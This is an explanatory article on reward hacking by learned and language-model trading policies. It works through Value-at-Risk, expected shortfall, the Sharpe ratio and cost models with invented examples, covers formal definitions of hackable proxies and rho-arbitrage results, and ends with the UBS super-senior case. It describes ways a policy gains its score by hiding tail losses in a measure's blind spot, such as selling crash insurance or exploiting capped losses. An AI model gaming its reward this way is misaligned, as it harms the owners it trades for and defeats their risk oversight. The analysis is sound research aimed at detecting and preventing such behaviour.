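# Reward hacking of risk and cost measures by learned trading policies

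## Trading policies, risk measures and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores well on the measure its designers trained it on but does badly at what they wanted that measure to stand for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Once people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop being a good guide. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

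The owner of a portfolio might want it to grow without a ruinous loss, but an optimiser needs a number. The owner therefore supplies one, such as a risk figure, a ratio of return to risk, profit after estimated trading costs, or the result at the end of the quarter. That number is the *proxy*, and what the owner wants is the *true objective*. A proxy only approximates the true objective, and its *blind spot* is the set of outcomes, positions or dates that it ignores or underweights. A trading system that searches hard enough for a higher score may get it by moving risk or cost into the blind spot. Skalse and colleagues list algorithmic trading among the uses of AI where such unintended behaviour could be catastrophic.

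### Learned trading policies

A policy is a rule that maps what a trading system observes to the positions it takes or the orders it places. A person can write one, such as "hold shares while the price is above its 200-day average, and otherwise hold cash." In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network, and training sets the network's adjustable numbers by trial and error.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such training, describes the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state, which for a trader might consist of recent prices, the current position, the remaining cash and the time left. It takes an action, such as placing an order or changing its position. The market then moves to a new state with some probability, and the system receives a reward, for example the day's profit less trading costs. A discount factor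 γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average discounted sum of its rewards, and training adjusts the network to increase J(π).

A trading policy can be trained in a backtest or a simulator. A backtest replays historical prices and calculates what the policy would have earned. Those prices stay the same however much the policy trades. A simulator generates prices from a model and can be built so that the policy's orders affect them. In both settings, the reward depends on assumptions written into the code about the price at which an order is filled, the fee, or the interest on borrowed money.

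Some newer trading systems are built around a large language model. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual loop. A perception module turns news, company filings and price series into an observation, a memory supplies past experience, the language model reasons to a decision, and an execution module converts the decision into orders. The survey's core group includes only systems that produce tradable actions (orders, position changes or portfolio weights) and whose developers evaluated those actions in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Such a system is a policy too, even if nobody trained it on a trading reward. Developers who keep whichever prompt or memory design gave the best backtest are also optimising a proxy, though more slowly than training would.

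### Four measures on one table

Two invented policies will do for all the definitions. Holder owns a broad mix of shares and reshuffles it every month. Seller writes options that pay their buyers when the market falls steeply. It works like an insurer, collecting a premium in most months and paying out heavily in a few. A month can turn out in ten equally likely ways, with these returns in per cent before trading costs:

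| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seller | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −12 |

**Value-at-Risk (VaR)** is the smallest loss that will not be exceeded, with a stated probability, over a stated period. If L is the loss, with gains counted as negative losses, VaR at level α is the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α. A level of 99% is common in practice, but 80% is easier to follow with only ten outcomes. Holder avoids a loss in only seven of its ten outcomes but loses no more than 1% in nine, so its 80% VaR is 1%. Seller gains 2% in nine of its ten outcomes, so its 80% VaR is −2%. The 12% loss in the remaining outcome lies beyond the 80% level, so it does not affect the VaR.

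**Expected shortfall (ES)**, which many papers call conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst cases beyond the stated level. At the 80% level, it covers the worst two of the ten outcomes. Holder loses 2% and 1% in those, so its ES is 1.5%. Seller loses 12% in one and gains 2% in the other, so its ES is 5%.

The **Sharpe ratio** divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns. If the risk-free rate is zero, Holder's average return of 1% a month and standard deviation of 2% give it a ratio of 0.5. Seller's average return of 0.6% a month and standard deviation of 4.2% give it a ratio of about 0.14.

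A **cost model** is the formula a simulator or a reward uses to charge the policy for trading. The simplest is a flat rate. If Holder trades 40% of its portfolio each month and Seller 10%, a charge of 0.1% of the value traded comes to 0.04% and 0.01% of the portfolio. Large orders also have market impact, which means they move the price against the trader. Part of this impact is temporary and part is permanent. If the price moves in proportion to the size of the order, and the trader pays the worse price on every unit, the impact cost grows with the square of the order size. A fuller model might charge 0.1% × q + 0.5% × q², where q is the fraction of the portfolio traded. Holder's monthly cost is then 0.12%, three times what the flat rate charges, and the difference adds up to nearly one percentage point of return a year.

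| | Holder | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 80% VaR | 1% | −2% |
| 80% ES | 1.5% | 5% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Cost at the flat rate | 0.04% | 0.01% |

Holder scores better on average return, ES and the Sharpe ratio, while Seller scores better on VaR and the flat-rate cost. A real firm would have to estimate each of these figures from past returns, because it would not have a list of ten outcomes.

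### Objective, penalty or limit

A designer can put a risk or cost measure into training in three places, and the place matters about as much as the measure.

A risk measure can be the training objective itself, as when a designer trains a policy to maximise its Sharpe ratio. In the table, this objective selects Holder. Deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to hedge a derivative by minimising a risk measure of the final hedging error, also works this way. Training then rewards any improvement in the measure, regardless of how the policy achieves it.

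When risk is used as a penalty, the designer subtracts it from the return at some exchange rate λ, so the policy maximises average return − λ × risk − cost. Trading costs are nearly always included as a penalty like this. If λ is 0.5 and costs are ignored, using VaR as the risk measure gives Holder a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and Seller a score of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, because Seller's negative VaR turns the penalty into a bonus. Using ES instead reverses their ranking, with Holder scoring 0.25 and Seller −1.9.

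When VaR is used as a limit, training maximises the average return among policies whose VaR is at most 0.5%. Holder fails this limit and Seller meets it. Seller would also meet it at double the size, because doubling it doubles the gain in the nine good outcomes and so lowers the VaR further. A policy well inside the limit has no incentive to reduce its measured VaR, but one near the limit has a strong incentive, because any manoeuvre that lowers the measurement makes room for more return. Limits are a popular remedy for flawed rewards, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, doubt that they remove the difficulty, because in their view constrained training shifts the problem from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

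### Hackable pairs

Describing a policy as scoring well on a proxy and badly on the true objective leaves open how badly, and compared with what. Researchers have answered these questions in two main ways.

Skalse and colleagues define a property of two reward functions, given an environment and a set of available policies. Write P for the proxy reward, R for the true reward, and J(π, P) and J(π, R) for the value of policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

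J(π, P) < J(π′, P) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R).

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise. The definition does not address whether training would find such a change. The paper justifies this caution by arguing that nobody can predict well which policy deep reinforcement learning will produce.

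Their example is a household robot whose owner values three clean rooms at 1 each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0 on the proxy but loses by 1 to 2 in true value to the owner. Their intuition is that a designer can safely omit details as long as all the omitted ones together matter less than any one of those the reward keeps. Omitting Seller's crash easily fails that test, since the crash is 12% and the gains are 2%.

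Suppose Holder and Seller are the only policies available. The owner wants the highest average return, with every loss counted in full. The designer trains on a proxy that caps each month's loss at 1%, so that a few extreme months don't dominate the training. Holder averages 1.1% on this proxy and Seller averages 1.7%. With losses counted in full, Holder averages 1.0% and Seller 0.6%. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, because switching from Holder to Seller raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

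With a looser cut-off of 10%, Holder scores 1.0% on the proxy and Seller scores 0.8%. The order is now correct, and the rewards are unhackable on these two policies. They become hackable again, with no change to the reward, if the system can also run Seller at one and a half times the size, earning 3% in nine outcomes and losing 18% in the tenth. This version scores 1.7% on the proxy, above Holder, but its true average is 0.9%, below Holder's 1.0%.

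The main theorem in Skalse and colleagues covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose among actions at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A policy's value is a weighted sum, the reward at each state and action times how often the policy goes there, so rewards act like price lists for a basket of goods. If two lists differ in their relative prices, a shopper can swap goods so that the basket becomes more expensive on one list and less expensive on the other. The full set of stochastic policies allows the equivalent swap between states and actions. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. A finite set of policies always permits some non-trivial unhackable pair, though not necessarily the pair a designer is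 using.

### Worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues take that result to show that the definition is too strict, because almost no usable proxy could satisfy it. They argue that a better definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. For example, training a system on −R lowers the true reward, but hardly anyone would call that hacking. The definition should also set a threshold, so that a mediocre result does not count as hacking.

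Both come from a *base policy*, a trusted reference policy that stands for ordinary behaviour. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Formally, the correlation

r = E[(P − J(base, P)) × (R − J(base, R))] / (σ(P) × σ(R))

must be positive, where the expectation and the standard deviations σ are those under the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues scale J so that it is the average reward per step. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does: J(π, R) < J(base, R). The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that is optimal for it does this.

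Laidlaw and colleagues' running example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. When the policy was optimised directly for average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the main road ran freely while drivers on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in four more environments, covering pandemic control, insulin dosing, language-model training and a small grid world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but plain optimisation of the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's. None of the five environments involves trading, so the results support the definition but don't show how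 often trading policies hack their rewards.

With Holder as the base policy and the cut-off at 1%, the proxy differs from the true return only in outcome 10. Their correlation is 0.99, which makes it an excellent proxy by this standard. Optimising the proxy selects Seller, whose true average return of 0.6% is below Holder's 1.0%. Both definitions count this as reward hacking.

The two definitions can give different results when the base policy changes. A firm that has sold crash insurance for years might use Seller as its base policy. The correlation is then 1, because Seller has only two distinct returns and the cut-off keeps their order. Optimising the proxy again selects Seller, which is no worse than the base policy because it is the same policy, so there is no reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The pair of rewards is still hackable under the older definition,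 which has no base policy. Therefore, if a firm's existing practice already exploits a blind spot, any test that uses that practice as the base policy will show no reward hacking.

The definitions disagree in the opposite direction when policies tie on the proxy. At a cut-off of exactly 8%, Holder and Seller both average 1.0% on the proxy. Switching between them doesn't raise the proxy return, so Skalse and colleagues would call the proxy and true reward unhackable on these two policies. But Seller is also optimal for the proxy, and its true return is lower than that of Holder, the base policy, so Laidlaw and colleagues would call the proxy hackable. Their definition is more useful for a trading desk because, when a proxy gives a safe position and a dangerous one the same score, chance determines which one training settles on.

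Both definitions need some adjustment to fit the usual risk measures. Both papers define a policy's value as an average of rewards earned step by step, but VaR, ES and the Sharpe ratio are properties of a whole distribution of returns. A Sharpe ratio, for example, cannot be computed from a single month's return. The inequality for hackable pairs carries over easily because it uses only two scores per policy. Seller beats Holder on VaR alone but loses on the true average. The theorem about all stochastic policies does not carry over as easily, because its proof uses the weighted sum. The correlation definition requires choosing what to correlate, for instance the VaR and the true result of many separate quarters under the base policy, and different choices can give different answers.

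### Bad luck, wanted risk and better trades

A large loss does not prove that a policy hacked its reward. Holder loses money in three months out of ten, and the proxy counts nearly all of those losses. Both definitions compare averages over all possible outcomes, and a single run of results is weak evidence about an average. A run can also make a policy look better than it is. Seller has a 53% chance of going six months without a crash (0.9 to the sixth power). During those months it earns a steady 2% per month, and anyone judging by results would prefer it to Holder. To tell hacking from bad luck, an investigator has to consider what the policy would earn across the outcomes that did not occur, and whether its advantage on the proxy depends on losses that the proxy leaves out.

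The owner sets the true objective, and some owners want the risk. An owner might have to pay clients 2% every month and care only about how often the portfolio covers the payment. Seller covers it in nine outcomes out of ten and Holder in four, so Seller is the better policy for this owner, and a proxy that favours Seller ranks the two policies correctly. But almost any behaviour can look intended if the owner may describe the objective afterwards. Calling a behaviour reward hacking therefore requires a true objective that somebody wrote down, or at least could have stated, before the losses occurred.

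Strange behaviour alone does not prove reward hacking. A policy might trade at odd hours because costs are lower then, which raises both the proxy and the true return, as the owner intended.

A policy is harder to judge when it finds a better trade and exploits a blind spot at the same time. Suppose training finds an improvement worth 0.5% a month over Holder, for a true average of 1.5%, and then adds a small insurance sale that earns 0.2% in nine outcomes and loses 2.8% in the tenth. The sale costs the owner 0.1% a month on average, leaving 1.4%, but it raises the proxy from 1.55% to 1.73% because the proxy cuts off losses at 1%. The final policy still beats Holder by 0.4% a month, so no hacking has occurred by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, and an owner who compares only totals will see a success. However, the policies with and without the sale still form a hackable pair. To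 catch this, the owner has to compare the final policy with the same policy minus the suspect trade, as well as with the old base policy.

### Learned traders in late 2026

Few large firms let AI systems decide trades on their own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI in British finance on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that autonomous trading and execution remain limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a *Financial Times* article on the survey in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). It reports that about 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Only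 about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported. Traders seem to agree that autonomous trading is limited. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026), they cite the risk of rogue agents as one reason their jobs are safe for a while.

These figures mostly concern general-purpose agents, but a learned policy can have a much narrower job, such as splitting one large order over an afternoon. The Dutch markets regulator's *AI in Capital Markets* (AFM, 2026) describes AI as integral to how capital markets operate, with uses from pre-trade analysis to order execution. The trade site LiquidityFinder reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Private investors are less cautious than the banks. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors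 into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who build trading algorithms with AI tools and hand their share portfolios to AI agents.

In work up to September 2026, Xia and colleagues found 80 language-model trading systems that developers had tested in a closed loop. Only 47 of the 80 studies report transaction costs. The share is far higher among the more recently collected papers (46 of 61) than in the earlier batch (1 of 19), but the survey team coded the two batches differently and warns against reading the gap as a trend. For the 33 systems without reported costs, readers cannot tell how much of the published profit would remain after trading costs.

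## Rare losses that Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall miss

Seller's 12% loss did not affect its 80% VaR because the loss lay beyond the 80% level. A 99% VaR is likewise unaffected by losses beyond the 99% level.

Position A is a trade that gains 1 with probability 0.992 and loses 200 with probability 0.008. Its expected value is 0.992 × 1 − 0.008 × 200 = −0.608, so a policy that takes it costs the owner money on average. But the chance of a loss is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is −1, meaning a gain of 1. The VaR would still be −1 if the rare loss were 200,000. ES includes the loss because the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.8% in which A loses 200 and 0.2% in which it gains 1. The 99% ES is therefore (0.008 × 200 − 0.002 × 1) / 0.01 = 159.8.

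If a policy takes several units of A, VaR is lowest when they all lose in the same event, which is the most dangerous case. Two such units have a VaR of −2, although they lose 400 together with probability 0.8%. If the two units depend on independent events, the probability of losing 400 falls to 0.0064%, but their VaR rises to 199 because the chance that at least one of them loses is about 1.6%, which is above 1%. VaR therefore lacks subadditivity, which requires the risk of a combined position to be no greater than the sum of the separate risks. ES has this property. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, give subadditivity and related properties as part of the reason why the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, endorsed ES in 2012 and 2013.

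Whether training would select A depends on how the designer uses VaR. Training on average profit alone would favor cash, which earns 0. If VaR is used as a penalty, A's negative VaR becomes a bonus of λ, much as Seller's did. Any λ above 0.608 then makes A score better than cash, and makes two units in the same event score better than one. A short record reveals even less about A than it did about Seller. At one trade a month, A has a 62% chance of going five years without a loss. In a test that counts past losses beyond the VaR, the expected rate is 1%, and A's would be about 0.8%.

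### A trade that expected shortfall rates as safer than cash

ES fails on a different kind of trade. Position B sells, for a price q, a claim that pays its buyer 1 in a state of probability p. It is crash insurance reduced to its simplest form. The policy collects q now and owes 1 if the crash comes. Ignoring interest, and provided that p is smaller than 1 − a, the ES at level a is

ES = p/(1 − a) − q.

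ES averages over the worst 1 − a of outcomes, which include the crash, so the payment of 1 adds only p/(1 − a) to the ES. The premium of q counts in full because the policy receives it in every outcome. With p = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and a = 97.5%, the ES is 0.004 − 0.01 = −0.006. Selling 1,000 claims gives an ES of −6, although the policy then loses 990 in a crash. Selling 10,000 claims looks safer because the ES falls to −60, but the crash loss rises to 9,900.

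This happens whenever q/p exceeds 1/(1 − a). At the 97.5% level, the buyer must pay more than 40 times the probability of the payout, and in the example the buyer pays 100 times. People pay more than the odds justify for a payout that arrives in a crash, because money is scarce then, but how much more has to be measured from real prices.

B can also let a portfolio carry other risks within its ES limit. Suppose a portfolio has an ES of 10 and a limit of 4. Because ES is subadditive, adding 1,000 claims brings the ES down to 4 or less. The portfolio now meets its limit, but the added claims could lose 990.

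Unlike A, B makes money on average, 0.0099 per claim, and an owner with plenty of capital might reasonably want some of it. The harm comes from the size of the position, which ES does not limit. Raising the ES level helps only against a particular claim. This claim's ES is exactly zero at the 99% level but 0.01 at 99.5%, so the higher level counts it as risky. A policy that can trade many claims may still find a rarer state with a higher q/p.

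### Why the limit does not bind

Armstrong and Brigo proved a theorem about this weakness for traders who work under a risk limit. Their 2017 paper covers ES in markets where a trader can buy or sell any payoff. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) extends the result to other risk measures and to markets where some payoffs are unavailable. The argument has three premises.

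The trader has to care little about extreme losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people tend to be cautious about gains but willing to gamble when they face losses. A plot of utility (the value a person attaches to an outcome) against money is then S-shaped. It flattens for large gains and large losses, so losing a second 100 hurts less than losing the first. Armstrong and Brigo point out that limited liability can produce the same preference in a rational person. Traders who bring down a bank lose their jobs and perhaps their reputations, but they don't repay the bank. In the extreme case, the utility of a result x is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

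The next premise is positive homogeneity, ρ(λX) = λρ(X), where ρ is the risk measure, X is a position and λ is any positive number. Both VaR and ES have this property, which is why doubling Seller lowered its VaR further. The market must also scale this way, meaning the trader can buy or sell any quantity at the quoted price. Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since it rules out quantity limits and market impact.

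Finally, the market must contain a statistical arbitrage relative to the risk measure, called a *ρ-arbitrage*. This is a trade that costs nothing to enter or pays the trader up front, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. Position B meets all three conditions. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, which can never lose money, a ρ-arbitrage can lose a great deal as long as ρ does not count the loss.

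The conclusion takes one line to prove for coherent risk measures, a family that includes ES and requires both subadditivity and positive homogeneity. Start with any portfolio Y that meets the limit and add λ units of a ρ-arbitrage X. Then

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

For any λ, the new portfolio costs no more than Y and still meets the limit. As λ grows, the limited-liability trader's expected utility grows without bound, so the limit does not constrain that trader, no matter how low the risk manager sets it. Armstrong and Brigo also prove the converse, that if a limit based on a coherent measure is ineffective in this sense, the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. A VaR limit at the same level and of the same size is weaker still, because a position's VaR never exceeds its ES.

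The same trades are very bad for the owner. Suppose the owner's utility is minus the square of any loss, and zero for gains. With 1,000 claims of type B, the trader's expected utility is about 10 and the owner's is −98. With a million claims, the trader's is about 10,000 and the owner's is −98 million. Armstrong and Brigo show that this divergence holds for any owner whose dislike of losses eventually grows faster than the losses.

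### Do such trades exist?

VaR and ES are positively homogeneous in any market, but whether a ρ-arbitrage exists depends on the market. Armstrong and Brigo show that, in a market where any payoff can be bought, one exists for ES at level a exactly when some states have a price-to-probability ratio of at least 1/(1 − a). In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, if the share's expected return differs from the risk-free rate, that ratio has no upper bound, so a ρ-arbitrage exists however strict the ES level is.

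The theorem is correct about the model, but nobody could carry out the trade in practice. If interest is zero and a share has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over a year, a simple crash claim that gets past a 97.5% ES limit must pay only when the share's log return falls about 7.5 standard deviations below its mean. Under the model, the probability of such a fall is about 3 in 100 trillion. A policy would have to sell some 780 billion of these claims to collect a premium of 1.

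A policy limited to assets with normally distributed returns has even less opportunity for ρ-arbitrage. At the 99% level, the ES of such a portfolio is 2.665 times its standard deviation, minus its average return. A ρ-arbitrage would therefore need a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo call unrealistic over a year or less.

The most relevant evidence comes from their test on real option prices. On each day of the week beginning 10 February 2014, they collected bid and ask prices for S&P 500 options expiring on 22 March. For each day, they searched for the portfolio with the lowest ES among those that cost nothing or less to enter when buying at the ask price and selling at the bid. They then narrowed the tail that ES averages over until no ρ-arbitrage remained.

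The search also needs a probability for every possible index level, which came from one of two models. The first was a GARCH model, in which volatile days tend to follow volatile days, fitted to past returns and simulated a million times. Under it, ρ-arbitrages existed on all five days even when ES covered only the worst 0.39% of outcomes, and in some runs when it covered only the worst 0.01%. The second was a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the option prices. Under it, ρ-arbitrages existed every day at the 0.01% tail. Ordinary limits use the worst 1% or 2.5%, so ρ-arbitrages existed at those levels under both models, with trading costs included.

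This result covers only one week and one expiry date. Two runs of the GARCH model on the same day also sometimes gave very different answers, such as 0.29% and below 0.01% on 11 February, because so few simulated outcomes fall that far into the tail. Under the mixture model, a trade that looks safe even in the worst 0.01% of outcomes is close to a riskless profit, which suggests that the search was partly exploiting small gaps between the fitted model and the quoted prices. A policy trained against that model could exploit the same gaps.

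### Limited liability in a reward function

None of this work involved training a policy. Armstrong and Brigo calculated the best trade for a person with certain preferences. A neural network can't lose its job as a human trader can, but its designer can accidentally give it limited liability, for example by capping the penalty for large losses in its reward.

One way is clipping, which caps the losses that the reward counts. Clipping put Seller ahead of Holder under the 1% cut-off. If the reward caps losses at c, position A appears to earn an average of 0.992 − 0.008c, which is positive for every c below 124. With a cap of 10, that average is 0.912. A capped reward meets the 2017 theorem's condition on losses because the trader's dissatisfaction stops growing once losses reach the cap.

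Episodes that end at ruin have a similar effect. Suppose a simulator gives the policy an account of 100, pays out its gains at each step, and stops the episode when the account is empty. Position A would lose 200, but the simulator records a loss of only 100. The policy also loses its future gains when the episode ends, but with a discount factor of 0.99, taking A at every step until ruin is still worth about +10.7 by the simulator's accounting, against 0 for holding cash. If the final step counted the whole loss of 200, the value would be about −33.9. The designer can fix this particular problem by subtracting the unpaid debt from the last reward.

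Position B needs no floor. A position's ES is never less than its average loss, so any trade with a negative ES makes money on average. A policy trained on average profit under an ES limit would therefore take as much of B as it could. Training on samples adds to the problem, because a state with probability 0.0001 is missing from 37% of batches of 10,000 simulated outcomes. In those batches, B looks like a premium with no obligation.

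A learned policy might still never find such a trade, or a cap on its positions might make the theorem irrelevant. Experiments are needed to determine whether hedging networks trained on ES find these trades.

### Limits on expected utility

Armstrong and Brigo propose replacing the ES limit with a limit on expected utility, using a utility function whose penalty for a loss grows faster than the loss. For example, the risk manager could require the average squared loss to stay below 1. With N claims of type B, that average is 0.0001 × (0.99N)², so the policy can sell at most 101 of them, whereas the ES limit would let it sell any number.

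They prove that in a market with finitely many instruments, a limit of this kind fails to restrict the trader with limited liability only if the market contains a true arbitrage. When every payoff is for sale, the result requires an extra condition. If the limit uses losses raised to a power γ above 1, the average of the price-to-probability ratio raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) must be finite. For squared losses, this is the average squared ratio. The Black–Scholes model satisfies the condition for every γ above 1 because, although its ratio has no upper bound, extreme values are rare enough to keep the average finite.

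This remedy gives up positive homogeneity, so a firm that doubles all its positions more than doubles its measured risk. Some regulators might consider that unfair to large firms. Armstrong and Brigo reply that larger institutions should be able to manage risk better, and that a limit cannot work in all market conditions unless it tightens with size. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures*, reach a similar conclusion by studying how to choose a portfolio by its return and risk. They require a measure to be sensitive to large losses, meaning roughly that a trade able to lose money must count as risky once it is large enough. They propose Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, a variant that stays close to ES but meets this requirement.

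All these remedies depend on the estimate of p. If the risk model assigns the crash in B a tenth of its real probability, the squared-loss limit allows 319 claims instead of 101. If the model assigns it zero probability, the number of claims has no cap. An expected-utility limit corrects how ES weighs a rare loss, but it cannot account for a loss that the model leaves out.

### Limits applied continuously

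The results so far concern limits that apply once, to the portfolio's final value. Trading firms usually check risk at least daily, and *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) shows that such frequent checks can make a large difference.

Their trader has an S-shaped utility and can hold one share and a risk-free bond. At every moment, a risk manager calculates the VaR or ES over the next short period, Δ, as if the trader's holding would stay the same. With zero interest, the 99% VaR of a holding worth Π is

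Π × (2.33 × σ√Δ − μΔ),

where μ is the share's expected annual return and σ is its annual volatility. If the bracket is positive, a larger holding has a larger VaR, and any finite limit caps it. If the bracket is negative, the share behaves like position B and a larger holding looks safer. Which case applies depends on whether the share's Sharpe ratio, μ/σ, is below 2.33/√Δ. The size of the limit has no influence on this. A manager who worries that the limit isn't binding must shorten the period or look further into the tail.

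A share passes this test easily. The threshold for a daily VaR is about 37, while the share in their numerical example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, from an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 25%. A daily 99% VaR limit of 1% of capital would cap holdings of that share at about 28% of capital.

In the Black–Scholes model, a trader can imitate a crash claim by buying and selling the share, but this can require an enormous holding as expiry nears and the price approaches the trigger. The cap works because it forbids such a holding, so a trader who knows about it cannot count on completing the strategy.

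When the limit binds, its size matters. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the effect of a limit on 99% expected shortfall over 30 trading days. A small limit made a risk-averse manager slightly better off, because the trader invested cautiously in a profitable share. Once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred no trading.

The protection disappears if the trader can buy and sell derivatives at model prices. The trader then sells a crash claim that is well within the limit and, whenever market moves push the measured risk close to the limit, replaces it with a new claim that also passes. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can do this with a finite number of replacements, with probability 1. The limit holds at every moment, yet the expected utility can be as high as the trader likes. They suggest restricting such a trader with an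 expected-utility limit at each moment instead. For a learned policy, the list of instruments it may trade could therefore matter more than the choice between VaR and ES, because a daily limit that restrains a policy trading shares fails on one that sells options freely.

### A cautious investor under a VaR limit

A VaR limit can increase extreme losses even when the investor dislikes them. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out how an ordinary risk-averse investor, with neither S-shaped utility nor limited liability, would respond to a VaR limit on final wealth.

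In an invented example, an investor starts with 100 and can buy payoffs in three states: good (90% probability), slump (9%) and crash (1%). A payoff of 1 costs 0.80 in the good state, 0.15 in the slump and 0.05 in the crash, so protection against the crash costs five times its expected payoff. The investor maximises the average logarithm of final wealth, and the VaR limit requires that wealth to be at least 90 with 99% probability.

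| Final wealth | Good (90%) | Slump (9%) | Crash (1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 112.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 99% VaR limit | 106.9 | 90.0 | 19.0 |
| Floor of 90 in every state | 102.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

To meet the limit, the investor has to protect wealth in the slump by giving up some in the other two states, so wealth in the crash falls from 20 to 19. The change is small, but it makes the worst outcome worse. Basak and Shapiro prove that, in general, the investor insures against middling losses and leaves the worst states uninsured, up to exactly the probability that the limit ignores, because those states are the most expensive to insure. Which states are left uninsured doesn't depend on the investor's tastes or wealth. The probability of a large loss stays within the limit, but when one occurs it is larger than it would have been without the limit.

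They propose limiting expected losses instead of the probability of losses. They report that, for reasonable settings of their model, expected losses under VaR management may be several times those under their alternative. They also find that share prices become more volatile in falling markets when many investors manage risk by VaR.

Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, object that this conclusion depends on applying the limit only once. When they recalculated VaR over time, as firms commonly do, the trader's optimal risk exposure was always lower than without a limit, and extreme losses were less likely. They could also convert a limit on tail losses, similar to ES, into an equivalent VaR limit and back.

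The two results are compatible, and the difference between them also matters when training a policy. Putting a VaR limit on the profit at the end of an episode recreates the problem in Basak and Shapiro, while checking the VaR of the current position at every step is closer to the setting in Cuoco, He and Isaenko, at least if the policy can't trade options.

### UBS and the super-senior positions

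The Swiss bank UBS held a position of this general kind in 2007. The case is evidence that a real firm's risk figures could miss this kind of loss, but people made the decisions, so we can't infer from it whether a learned policy would find such a position.

UBS packaged bonds backed by American mortgages into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income and losses from a pool of bonds into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses. The top layer, called super senior, loses money only after the layers below it are gone, so it had an AAA rating and paid very little interest. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which confirmed the causes UBS had identified in its own inquiry, describes how the bank came to hold about $50 billion of super senior layers. Outside investors found the yield unattractive, but UBS lent to its own trading desks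 on cheap terms, and a desk could immediately record the small difference between the yield and the funding cost as profit. Because the margin was thin, only large positions were worth having. UBS had bought $20.8 billion of the total from other firms, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

The desk hedged many of the positions, but only slightly. According to the passages in Salmon, it bought protection against losses on typically 2% to 4% of the position, concluded from statistics of past price movements that this was enough, and then considered the position fully hedged. If a hedge covers the first 3 of any loss on a holding of 100, a fall of 2 costs the holder nothing and a fall of 40 costs 37. Euromoney's *Editors letter* attributes the confidence in the hedge to a five-year history in which asset-backed securities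 had been calm.

The Banking Commission found that UBS regarded the positions as "VaR neutral" and therefore left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers saw mortgage exposure only net of hedges, and a position with 2% to 4% protection counted as hedged. A limit on face value would have restricted the holdings whatever their VaR, but most business lines had none. UBS kept adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, and the managers of the fixed-income business considered asking for higher risk limits.

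When the American housing market fell, UBS wrote down about $21.7 billion on the super seniors, roughly half of its $42.8 billion of write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008. At the end of 2007, the thinly hedged positions accounted for about 63% of the super-senior losses.

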